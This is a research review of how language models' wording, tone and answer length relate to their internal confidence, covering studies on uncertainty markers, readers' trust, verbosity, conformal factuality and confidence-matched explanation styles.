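Perhaps models do express their confidence, but with words that mean something different to them than to people. A model might write "perhaps" mainly when it is quite sure, and a reader who knew this could still learn from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. They instructed the models to use at most one uncertainty marker per sentence when unsure, so the results describe requested hedging and not default tone. For each marker E they calculated its *marker internal confidence*, the average internal confidence of the S sentences in which a model used it:

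$$\mathrm{MIC}(E)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E}C(s)$$

Sentences without a marker formed their own category. If a model wrote "perhaps" in four sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the MIC of "perhaps" would be 0.85 for that model and dataset.

Within a dataset, the MICs were close together, with a standard deviation between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 8%, so if its markers averaged 0.80, most would fall between about 0.74 and 0.86. By contrast, confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Even someone who knew exactly how a model used each marker would therefore learn little about its confidence in a sentence from which marker it used.

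The meaning of a marker also changed with the subject. When Liu and Cohan used a marker's MIC to predict internal confidence in new sentences from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16. On other datasets it was between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The same phrase tended to go with higher confidence in datasets where the model was right more often, so a reader would have to know how difficult the subject was for the model to interpret the phrase.

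The order of the markers seemed more stable at first. In most models, the markers that went with higher confidence in one dataset also did so in others, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more. But much of this came from the contrast between sentences with a marker and sentences without one. The correlations usually fell sharply when Liu and Cohan left out the unmarked sentences:

| Model | With unmarked sentences | Markers only |
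|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Whether these models hedge at all is a fairly consistent sign of their confidence, but their choice between "likely" and "perhaps" usually indicates much less. A system that needs several levels of tone probably has to set them from outside the model.

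### What tone does to readers

Firm wording can make readers less critical. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI explanation each. Each explanation ended with a verdict on whether the behaviour in a scene, described by a picture and a short text, was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others contained a planted error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). The researchers varied the tone by swapping words, using "might" and "possibly" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in the confident one, and checked that this didn't change the length. The experiment therefore tests explicit statements of confidence and doubt.

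Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The last two answers used a scale from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone. The confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with the neutral tone, after adjusting for the type of error. The difference between the neutral and hedged tones was smaller, which suggests that removing words like "definitely" may do more good than adding words like "possibly".

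The percentages in the table appear to include the sound explanations. Across all tones, people reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. The table's average of 46% is close to the average of all four figures (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed types (58%). Some of the drop under a confident tone could therefore come from fewer false alarms. People may have become less willing to report errors without becoming worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. However, the drop was largest for missing steps, so at least some of it probably came from errors that people missed.

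Among people who read flawed explanations, those who reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed the error gave it 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 for sound explanations.

A second experiment varied the whole manner of explanation and found a smaller effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a pupil would pass a class. For each of 20 predictions, participants saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's own prediction. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations had similar average lengths, but the extremely persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language. This design mixes implicit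 cues with any explicit statements GPT-4o included.

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people were right. It also did not substantially change calibration, or how closely people's confidence in their own choices followed their accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found them overdone.

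The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. In Park and colleagues' experiment, tone did not change agreement with the AI. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, adding a neutral explanation clearly increased reliance, but making the explanation more persuasive did not increase it further. Tone did have an effect when people had to look for errors in the reasoning, which only Park and colleagues asked them to do.

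Marusich and colleagues' participants also had other ways to judge the AI. They could study the table and form their own view, and after every choice they learned whether they had been right. Over 20 rounds, that feedback gives a rough idea of how often the AI can be trusted, whatever its tone. Park and colleagues' participants saw a single explanation, on a moral question with no agreed answer, and got no feedback. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually lack feedback too, so tone may affect them more than it affected Marusich and colleagues' participants.

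Neither experiment tests style matching. Park and colleagues assigned the tone at random, and Marusich and colleagues gave each group one manner of explanation throughout, so the style contained no information about whether the AI was right. The lack of an effect on calibration is therefore weak evidence against matching style to the model's internal confidence. Marusich and colleagues also measured people's confidence in their own choices, whereas style matching aims to change their confidence in the model's answer.

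### Emotional and logical assertiveness

A system that adjusts tone without hedges needs other features that make a text sound confident. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, looked for such features inside a small model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained it to predict assertiveness ratings for 645 of the texts Ghafouri and colleagues had collected, then compared its hidden states for different texts. The middle layers most clearly separated 25 highly assertive texts from the other 620.

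The 25 texts formed two groups on a two-dimensional map of the hidden states. The researchers used summaries by ChatGPT to help label one group "emotional" and the other "logical". The emotional texts relied on feeling and the logical ones on facts, statistics and evidence. This division resembles the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people can be persuaded either by weighing arguments or by more superficial cues.

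The researchers then computed a direction in the hidden states for each group and removed one direction at a time. Removing the emotional direction made the model's predictions worse for emotional texts and for texts with low assertiveness. Removing the logical direction mainly affected the logical texts. The researchers describe the two components as orthogonal, meaning the directions are at right angles, so in principle one can change without the other.

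In the Tay Bridge example, a logical version might read, "The official inquiry and the records of the lost train both date the collapse to 1879." An emotional one might read, "The collapse in 1879 was a catastrophe that horrified the whole country." Neither contains a hedge or a word like "definitely", but both sound more confident than "The bridge collapsed in 1879."

For style matching, emotional language looks easier to adjust than logical assertiveness. A writer can tone down "a catastrophe that horrified the whole country" without changing the date. Logical assertiveness depends on the evidence cited, so reducing it removes information that a reader could check, and increasing it adds claims that may be wrong. But emotional language may not make people more confident in a factual answer, and the results for extremely persuasive explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment suggest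 that too much of it could put them off.

The evidence for two separate components is still limited. It comes from one small model and 25 highly assertive texts, which the researchers grouped by eye. They tested how removing each direction changed the model's predictions of assertiveness, but did not use the directions to generate text. A model that can detect two kinds of assertiveness in other people's writing may not be able to control them separately in its own.

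## Length and level of detail

Length is an implicit cue that readers notice without trying, and it is easier to measure and control than tone. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to have more confidence in an answer with a longer explanation. This tendency can mislead them, because on several kinds of task models write more when they are less likely to be right.

### Extra words in short answers

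Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, used the term *verbosity compensation* for one form of this. A model told to be concise adds words that could be removed without losing information, much as an unsure person talks around a question. The researchers tested 14 models on five sets of questions. Four sets required the model to find a fact in a long text or a collection of documents, and the fifth used exam questions. Every reference answer had at most three words, and the prompt asked for a single phrase if possible. Any reply of more than three tokens counted as verbose.

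All the models wrote some verbose replies. Llama 3 70B was verbose least often, in 14% of its replies on average. GPT-4o was verbose in 29% of its replies on average across the five datasets, and in 50.4% of its replies to questions about books and film scripts.

The researchers measured the quality of the replies by recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the reply. This measure favours long replies, because each extra word is another chance of a match. Even so, concise replies had higher recall in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set, and the average gap was 12 points. The largest gap was for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers, where recall was 55.8% for concise replies and 28.2% for verbose ones. The biggest exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verbose replies about books and scripts scored 9.4 points higher than its concise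 ones.

Some of the extra words were evasive. When asked for the size of a dataset, one model replied, "It is very large". Another, asked what costumes some teenagers have to wear, listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit. Other replies repeated the question or added unnecessary formatting. Added detail is more likely to mislead. When asked who ran the fastest 40-yard dash in American football, a model gave the wrong name and a time of 4.24 seconds. The exact time makes the reply look better informed than the name alone would.

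Zhang and colleagues also measured the uncertainty of four models. For three open models they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own words, and for a closed one they used disagreement among repeated samples. Uncertainty rose with the length of the reply in all four. The researchers suggest that an uncertain model spreads its probability over many possible first tokens and picks a safe one, such as the start of a phrase that repeats the question. It then needs a longer sentence to finish what it began. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only a few examples.

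A three-token cut-off is also of little use for studying the choice between a sentence and a paragraph. Adding "probably" can push a reply over the limit, so the measure doesn't fully separate length from explicit statements of uncertainty. The pattern did reappear in longer text, though. When two models reasoned step by step and any step of more than ten tokens counted as verbose, the recall gaps were 11 to 25 points.

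*The First Token Knows* (2026) later tested short answers and found a weaker link. It compared answer length with a confidence score taken from the start of each answer, for a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. On two sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the correlations were between −0.11 and −0.25, so longer answers tended to have slightly lower confidence. After an adjustment for whether each answer was right, the correlations on PopQA almost vanished (−0.02 to −0.04), which means length and confidence were related there mainly because wrong answers tended to be both longer and less confident. On TriviaQA, a correlation of up to −0.18 remained.

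### Long solutions and medical answers

In mathematics, length is a much better indicator of correctness. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared right and wrong solutions by small open models on six sets of problems. Shorter solutions were much more likely to be right, especially compared with those of more than 10,000 tokens. Solutions close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, partly because the model ran out of space. But shorter solutions were also more likely to be right among those the model had finished. The pattern was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, than in models trained to imitate worked examples.

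*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests length alone as a confidence score for eight models. Its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.93 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and up to 0.965 on another set, AMC. That is better than most of the estimators Seifi and colleagues tested, though on a very different task. Training for reasoning made no visible difference, with an average AUC of 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. The marking required an exact match with the correct answer, so a marker's preference for long or short solutions could not have inflated the result.

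Harder problems need longer solutions and also produce more errors, which probably explains most of the link between length and errors. The signal therefore depends on length varying with the difficulty of the task. It also comes from the full output, including any reasoning before the answer, so a reader who sees only the final answer misses most of that length.

The link between length and correctness disappeared in a medical test. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, including fairly recent ones such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The median length was 280 tokens for right answers and 256 for wrong ones. When the models also received a report compiled from a radiology reference source, the medians were 660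 for right answers and 668 for wrong ones.

The researchers compared the lengths using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random right answer is longer than a random wrong one, minus the chance that it is shorter. It converts directly into an AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1+\delta}{2}$$

The deltas were 0.04 and −0.004, which give AUCs of 0.52 and 0.498. A radiologist who trusted the longer answers would have done about as well as one who guessed. The comparison appears to pool all the models. Some models write more than others whatever the question, so pooling could hide a pattern within some of them.

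Readers who trust longer text are therefore likely to be misled by padded short answers and by long solutions, and length helps them very little in the radiology test. Developers who want length to be informative have to control it.

### Setting the length from a score

The simplest method is a length instruction that depends on the model's internal confidence. For example, a system might draft an answer and estimate the chance that it is right. The instruction could then set the length to a full paragraph if the estimate is at least 0.9, two sentences if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and one sentence otherwise. It would also forbid hedges, so that length is the only cue to the model's confidence.

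Verbosity compensation makes it harder to control length by instruction. If models exceed a length limit mostly when they are unsure, they will tend to exceed it in just the cases where the system is meant to give a short answer. The system would have to check the length afterwards and ask for a rewrite. Zhang and colleagues instead had their system discard verbose replies from a weaker model and pass those questions to a stronger one. With Mistral 7B as the weaker model and GPT-4o as the stronger one, this cut the share of verbose replies about research papers from 64% to 17%.

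The limit should also apply only to the answer the reader sees. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they reduced the number of tokens a model could generate, because this cut off its reasoning. A system that enforced brevity this way could make a doubtful answer wrong.

A length instruction also does not specify which details to include. A high confidence score for the year of the Tay Bridge disaster applies only to the year, not to the other details that would fill a paragraph. Choosing those details requires a confidence score for every claim.

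### Dropping doubtful claims

Suppose a model's account of the disaster contains five claims, with these probabilities of being right:

- The bridge collapsed in 1879 (0.97).
- A passenger train was crossing it (0.93).
- There was a violent storm (0.85).
- Nobody on the train survived (0.6).
- The inquiry blamed the design, construction and maintenance (0.4).

If the probabilities are accurate, the expected number of false claims is the sum of each claim's chance of being wrong:

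$$0.03+0.07+0.15+0.4+0.6=1.25$$

A threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three claims and cuts the expected number of false ones to 0.03 + 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.25. The answer becomes, "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879 in a violent storm, while a passenger train was crossing." The table shows the effects of other thresholds. The last column also assumes that errors in different claims are independent.

| Threshold | Claims kept | Expected false claims | Expected true claims | Chance that all are right |
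|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.65 | 3.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.90 |

The threshold of 0.8 removes two claims that both happen to be true, so in this case the reader loses two facts and avoids no error. Over many answers, if the probabilities are accurate, half of the claims dropped in this way would be false.

The probabilities are often not accurate, however. A threshold of 0.8 would have let through at least one of the false claims in Meyer and colleagues' test. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid this dependence by choosing the threshold from marked examples. Their method has four steps:

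1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. The system scores each claim. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.
3. The system removes every claim that scores below the threshold.
4. GPT-4 merges the remaining claims into a new text.

To set the threshold, people first mark the claims in n example answers as right or wrong. For each answer, the system finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. It sorts these n values from low to high and uses the one in position k, where α is the share of answers that may still contain an error:

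$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 50 examples and α = 0.2, k is 40.8 rounded up, or 41. A new question of the same kind also has a lowest safe threshold, which is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places before, between and after the 50 known values. The chance that the 41st value is high enough for it is therefore 41/51, or 0.804. In general, if there are no ties and merging neither adds nor removes claims, then

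$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{all remaining claims are right})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, but bad scores make the system delete more, and in the worst case it deletes everything.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets and marked the claims themselves. Only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. The method raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. The removals were spread across the biographies, most of which lost about half of their content. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share of fully correct answers started at about 75% and rose by about 15 percentage points when the system removed a quarter of the claims. In mathematics, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth of the steps.

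The guarantee is an average over questions. If biographies of famous and obscure people were equally common, a system could meet a target of 80% by being fully right in 95% of the famous ones and 65% of the obscure ones. The results also depended on which examples were used to set the threshold, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a system with a target of 80% could easily end up at 71% or 89%.

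In a chain of reasoning, removing one step can leave later steps unsupported, even if those steps are true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore also requires the remaining claims to form a coherent argument.

Dropping claims is not strictly a change of style, because it changes what the answer asserts. It also changes what readers should infer from length. A length instruction shortens doubtful answers so that readers trust them less. Conformal factuality shortens them until they are about as reliable as the target requires, so readers who distrusted the short ones would often be wrong. A firm tone throughout suits conformal factuality much better than it suits a length instruction.

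### Giving a coarser answer

A system can also keep a doubtful claim but make it less specific. Seven of the model's ten sampled replies dated the Tay Bridge disaster to 1879, and nine dated it to the 1870s, so the year gets a confidence of 0.7 and the decade 0.9. If the system requires a confidence of 0.8, it can give the decade without the year. The answer needs no hedge and is still useful to someone who only wants to know the period.

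Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, developed a method that samples several replies and asks a model to state what they have in common, or to answer "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. When they asked ChatGPT for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils, it gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 in different replies. The combined answer is "1958", which is correct.

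Ordinary tests would mark that as wrong if the reference answer were a full date. The researchers therefore built a set of 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 acceptable answers each, ordered from specific to coarse. For one question about a birthplace, the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level, and its informativeness depends on the level i that it matches:

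$$\text{informativeness}=e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

The most specific answer scores 1, and a larger λ penalises coarse answers more. If λ is 0.5, "Essex" scores 0.61 and "England" 0.37. A wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0.

With ordinary decoding, about half of the answers from PaLM 2-M, a Google model, were wrong at every level of detail. Combining samples reduced this to between 35% and 37%. Letting the model say "I don't know" reduced it by a similar amount, but the model declined up to 20% of the questions, compared with 7% when combining samples. Of the combined answers, 20% were correct but coarse, compared with 5% for the alternatives.

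The best-known figure from this work, a gain of nearly 20 points in accuracy, comes from accepting the combined answers at any level of detail instead of only the most specific. With ordinary decoding the gain was about 5 points, which shows that the models rarely gave coarse answers by themselves. They often could have, even about obscure people and places. As subjects became less well known, accuracy on the most specific answer fell steeply, but accuracy levelled off when coarser answers also counted.

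A model may get some coarse answers right by guessing. Yona and colleagues point out that it could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name, while guessing the city would be much harder. This hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether to believe the answer, provided that the confidence score is accurate.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) extends the idea to claims in general. Its method rewrites an uncertain claim as a less specific one, whereas earlier methods deleted the claim or attached a statement of confidence. On the factual question sets SimpleQA and Natural Questions, more cautious settings made the answers less specific and more often true. The method can also produce training data that teaches a model to adjust how specific it is without a separate rewriting step.

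The theory behind conformal factuality covers both deletion and rewriting. Mohri and Hashimoto associate each answer with the set of more specific statements that would make it true. "The bridge collapsed in the 1870s" is true if it fell in 1877 or in 1879, so its set is larger than that of "the bridge collapsed in 1879". Deleting the date makes the set larger still. Both operations remove detail to make the answer more likely to be true, but rewriting can keep part of a claim that deletion would lose.

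### What readers lose

All of these methods remove the most from answers to hard questions, where readers often need an explanation and may rely on it to find a mistake. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested this by showing people right and wrong answers from a language model in three lengths. When the model was wrong, people still reached the right answer in an estimated 54% of cases with medium-length texts, but only 25% with short texts and 31% with long ones. People also did better with medium texts than with short ones across all answers, right and wrong.

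These figures are evidence against a rule that makes the least confident answers the shortest, since most of the errors would then appear at the length where people did worst. A better rule might use medium length for doubtful answers and reserve long explanations for confident ones, which contain fewer of the errors that are hard to find in a long text. But the participants had no reason to treat a short answer as a warning, because length in the experiment did not depend on whether the model was right. People who had learned that short answers were less reliable might have checked them more carefully.

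Readers may not learn this. A bare "1879" can sound like the reply of someone who knows the date too well to need to explain it. The usual length also depends on the question. "Paris" is a normal answer to a question about the capital of France, but a one-word answer about the causes of a war would seem strange. Someone who asks only one question has no other answer to compare, so a system would probably have to adjust length relative to what people expect for that kind of question.

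Omissions are even harder to interpret. Mohri and Hashimoto, for example, filtered a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. The original gave a date and place of birth and said that he had been nominated three times for a literary award. The filtered version left out these details and otherwise read like an ordinary short biography. A reader could not tell whether they were missing because the model had low confidence in them or because they were unimportant, and a follow-up question might bring back the claims that the system had removed. Training can add to the problem, since reward models tend to score longer answers higher, which works against any rule that shortens doubtful answers.

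These experiments do not show whether readers would adjust their confidence correctly if only the length of answers varied with the model's confidence. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* varied length independently of correctness and recorded whether people reached the right answer. Steyvers and colleagues matched answers to the model's confidence, but they used explicit statements, so we cannot attribute the effect to length.

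## Choosing the style from a confidence score

The simplest way to link style to internal confidence is a fixed rule that divides confidence scores into bands and assigns a style to each. Steyvers and colleagues tested such a rule, and their work is still the best-known evidence that readers benefit when a text matches the model's confidence. Their main result concerns explicit uncertainty statements, because their explanations opened with statements such as "I am not sure". They also separately varied the length of the explanations, which is an implicit cue.

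### How the experiments worked

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large test of school and professional subjects. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions, although the paper refers to it as GPT-4o, which is a larger model. The researchers measured internal confidence by the normalised probability of the chosen letter in multiple choice and by P(true) in trivia.

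The questions, 350 for each multiple-choice model and 336 for trivia, were chosen to spread roughly evenly from low to high confidence. In ordinary question sets, models answer a larger share of the questions confidently. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but only 63% of the selected ones.

The two main experiments had 301 participants in the United States. Each participant read the model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence score. Participants who were given multiple-choice questions then also chose an answer themselves. Those who were given trivia questions gave only the estimate, because the researchers didn't want to tempt them to look up the answers.

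In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. The model was prompted to explain why it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and to begin with "I am". The long versions came from prompts without a length instruction and had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The short versions came from prompts to use as few words as possible and had medians of 24 to 34 words. The shortest versions gave only the confidence level and the answer, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Each question appeared about equally often in each style, whatever the model's confidence in its answer.

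### What readers took from the default explanations

People who read the default explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. They were also much too confident on multiple-choice questions. Readers who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did about as well as the others. For GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and their calibration error was almost the same.

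Besides blaming preference training, Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the order of writing may make explanations sound too sure. Once a model has committed to an answer, it continues with text that makes this answer likely, and such text tends to be assertive. They compare this to how people overrate an option after choosing it. Their experiments tested neither possible cause.

### Effects of wording and length

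The opening statement strongly affected human confidence with all three models. People gave the lowest ratings after "I am not sure" and the highest after "I am sure". For each step between the three levels, the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was above 100. This is very strong evidence of an effect.

People were also more confident after long explanations than after short ones (a Bayes factor of 25), and more confident after short ones than after a bare statement (a Bayes factor above 100). But the extra text did not help them judge the answers. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with a Bayes factor of 0.23, moderate evidence that length made no difference to discrimination. Both AUCs are low partly because the opening statements were unrelated to the model's confidence at this stage.

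The three confidence levels were equally common at every length, so the difference in human confidence comes from the rest of the text. The comparison with the bare statements isolates the effect of length less well, because those contain no reasons. Long and short explanations both contain reasons, though the long ones usually contain more.

The effect may not grow steadily as explanations get longer. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada tested Japanese explanations for suggested travel routes. People accepted the suggestions more often with 300 or 1,000 characters of explanation than with 50, but acceptance did not differ significantly between 100 and 300 characters. Choosing a route is partly a matter of taste, so the experiment did not measure whether people recognised bad advice.

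*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* reports that people judged GPT-5's reasoning most accurately at medium length, but this is weak evidence against the finding that length doesn't affect how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The study had 24 participants and 15 texts, only seven of which were wrong, so each length had just two or three wrong texts. Each text also came in only one length, so differences between the questions may explain the result. For wrong answers, the 95% interval for people's accuracy was 13% to 42% with short texts and 36% to 71% with medium ones.

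Readers also have to interpret the styles in similar ways. To check this, Steyvers and colleagues calculated each participant's average rating for each of the nine styles and correlated these profiles between pairs of participants. The average correlation was 0.55 for both multiple-choice models and 0.34 for trivia. One reader's impression of a style is therefore a poor guide to another's, although the real agreement may be higher because each profile was noisy, with only four or five ratings per style.

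### The two-threshold rule

The rule takes the model's internal confidence p and two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, and selects the level of confidence that the explanation should express:

$$s(p)=\begin{cases}\text{“I am not sure”} & p\le\theta_1\\ \text{“I am somewhat sure”} & \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{“I am sure”} & p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

The thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. A GPT-3.5 answer would open with "I am not sure" at a confidence of 0.46, "I am somewhat sure" at 0.70, and "I am sure" at 0.90. The band between the thresholds is only 0.10 wide for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and 0.20 wide for PaLM2, so most answers get one of the two extreme styles.

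The researchers simulated what would happen if participants read only explanations chosen by the rule, which none of them had done. They took the ratings from the second experiment and kept only those where the explanation's style matched the rule's choice. For the answer with a confidence of 0.46, they kept the ratings of versions that opened with "I am not sure" and dropped the others. This left about a third of the ratings, or roughly 13 of each person's 40.

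The table compares the kept ratings with those from the first experiment. The last column shows how much of the perception gap the matching closed. For GPT-3.5, the calibration gap was 0.264 − 0.104 = 0.160. The error fell by 0.264 − 0.150 = 0.114, or 71% of that gap.

| Model | Measure | Internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched explanations | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
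| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 65% |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 48% |
| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | more than all |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 51% |

Given one right and one wrong answer from GPT-3.5, readers of the default explanations would rate the right one higher about 59% of the time. With explanations matched to the model's confidence, this rises to 69%. A uniformly more modest style could not produce such a gain. The model's own confidence score is higher for the right answer 75% of the time.

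With GPT-4o mini, the readers ended up better calibrated than the model, which looks odd. But the model was underconfident about trivia, and the researchers chose the thresholds by how well the readers' ratings fitted the truth, so a low threshold for "I am sure" can make up for the model's underconfidence. The calibration gap was only 0.024 to begin with, so the discrimination result matters more here.

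### Would the gains survive in real use?

Filtering the ratings is reasonable because the style of each explanation did not depend on the model's confidence. The kept ratings are therefore a fair sample of how people respond to matched explanations, at least when they read them among mismatched ones. The main weakness is that users of a matched system would read the explanations in a different context. In the experiment, all three opening statements were equally common, and "I am sure" was no more likely than "I am not sure" to introduce a right answer. Users of a matched system would see a different mixture, and over time some of them would learn how well the statements predict whether an answer is right.

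Choosing the style from a confidence score could increase or reduce the wording's effect on users. Users who learn that "I am not sure" comes with more errors may rely on the phrase more. But they may also pay less attention to the wording once they know how often the system is right. Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's observed accuracy influenced people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did (reviewed in Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*).

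The researchers tuned the thresholds on the same ratings that they used to measure the improvement. For each model and experiment, they searched a grid of values for the pair with the best combination of ECE and AUC. Any such search fits some chance patterns in the data, so the figures for matched explanations are probably somewhat too good.

A sensitivity analysis partly addresses this. Averaged over all the threshold pairs on the grid, GPT-3.5's readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649. This closes 38% of the calibration gap and 37% of the discrimination gap, a little over half of what the tuned thresholds achieved. For 52% of the pairs, there was at least moderate evidence that the AUC had improved. The average is a harsh test because it includes thresholds that nobody would choose, such as those that put "I am not sure" before almost every answer. Sensible thresholds set in advance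 would probably perform between the average and the tuned result. This could be checked by tuning the thresholds on half of the participants and measuring the effect on the other half.

The choice of questions also affects the size of the gaps. If readers gave every trivia answer a confidence of 0.85, their ECE would be 0.22 on the selected questions, where 63% of the answers were right, and 0 on the larger sample, where 85% were. So part of the calibration gain could disappear with everyday questions that the model mostly gets right. This argument hardly applies to PaLM2, whose accuracy was about 50% on both the selected questions and the full test. It doesn't apply to discrimination either. GPT-4o mini's internal confidence had an AUC of 0.85 on the larger sample and 0.78 on the selected questions, so matching might improve readers' discrimination more on the larger sample.

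The choice of questions can even lead people to agree with wrong answers more often than right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When participants saw a model's answer without sources or an explanation, they agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. The paper attributes this to its choice of questions. Any figure for how badly people judge default answers therefore depends on the questions used.

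### Length in the matched explanations

The rule chose the opening statement but not the length, so the kept ratings include long, short and bare versions at every level of confidence. Longer versions raised human confidence whether or not the answer was right, so mixing lengths added noise to the ratings and probably lowered the AUC. A system that kept length constant might do better than the table suggests, and one that used longer versions when the model was more confident might do better still.

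The experiment provides no direct evidence for matching by implicit cues alone, because the prompts required every matched text to open with an explicit statement of confidence. The models often added further statements of doubt, for example that more research might be needed to confirm the answer. The separate result on length shows that an implicit cue can change human confidence, but the researchers never linked length to the model's confidence.

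The published data would allow a small test of this. One could keep only the explanations that open with "I am somewhat sure", and select the long version for confident answers, the short version for less confident ones and that sentence alone for doubtful ones. The opening would be the same throughout, so any gain in discrimination would have to come from the rest of the text. About one rating in nine would remain, or roughly 270 for each model, which is too few for precise results but enough to detect a large effect.

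UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* described a more finished solution than the one tested. It reports Steyvers's view that language models can, with some tweaks, "be trained to provide explanations" that let users gauge uncertainty. In the experiments, the researchers prompted the models for explanations in several styles and selected among people's ratings afterwards, without training the models.

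### When the style prompt changes the answer

Style matching should leave the answer unchanged, but prompting for a style can also change the content. The paper's main example is a question about a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered A, that the two carts then have the same velocity. The short, low-confidence explanation begins, "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", but ends, "The correct answer is [D]", which stands for linear momentum. The main text leaves out that last sentence, which appears only in the appendix.

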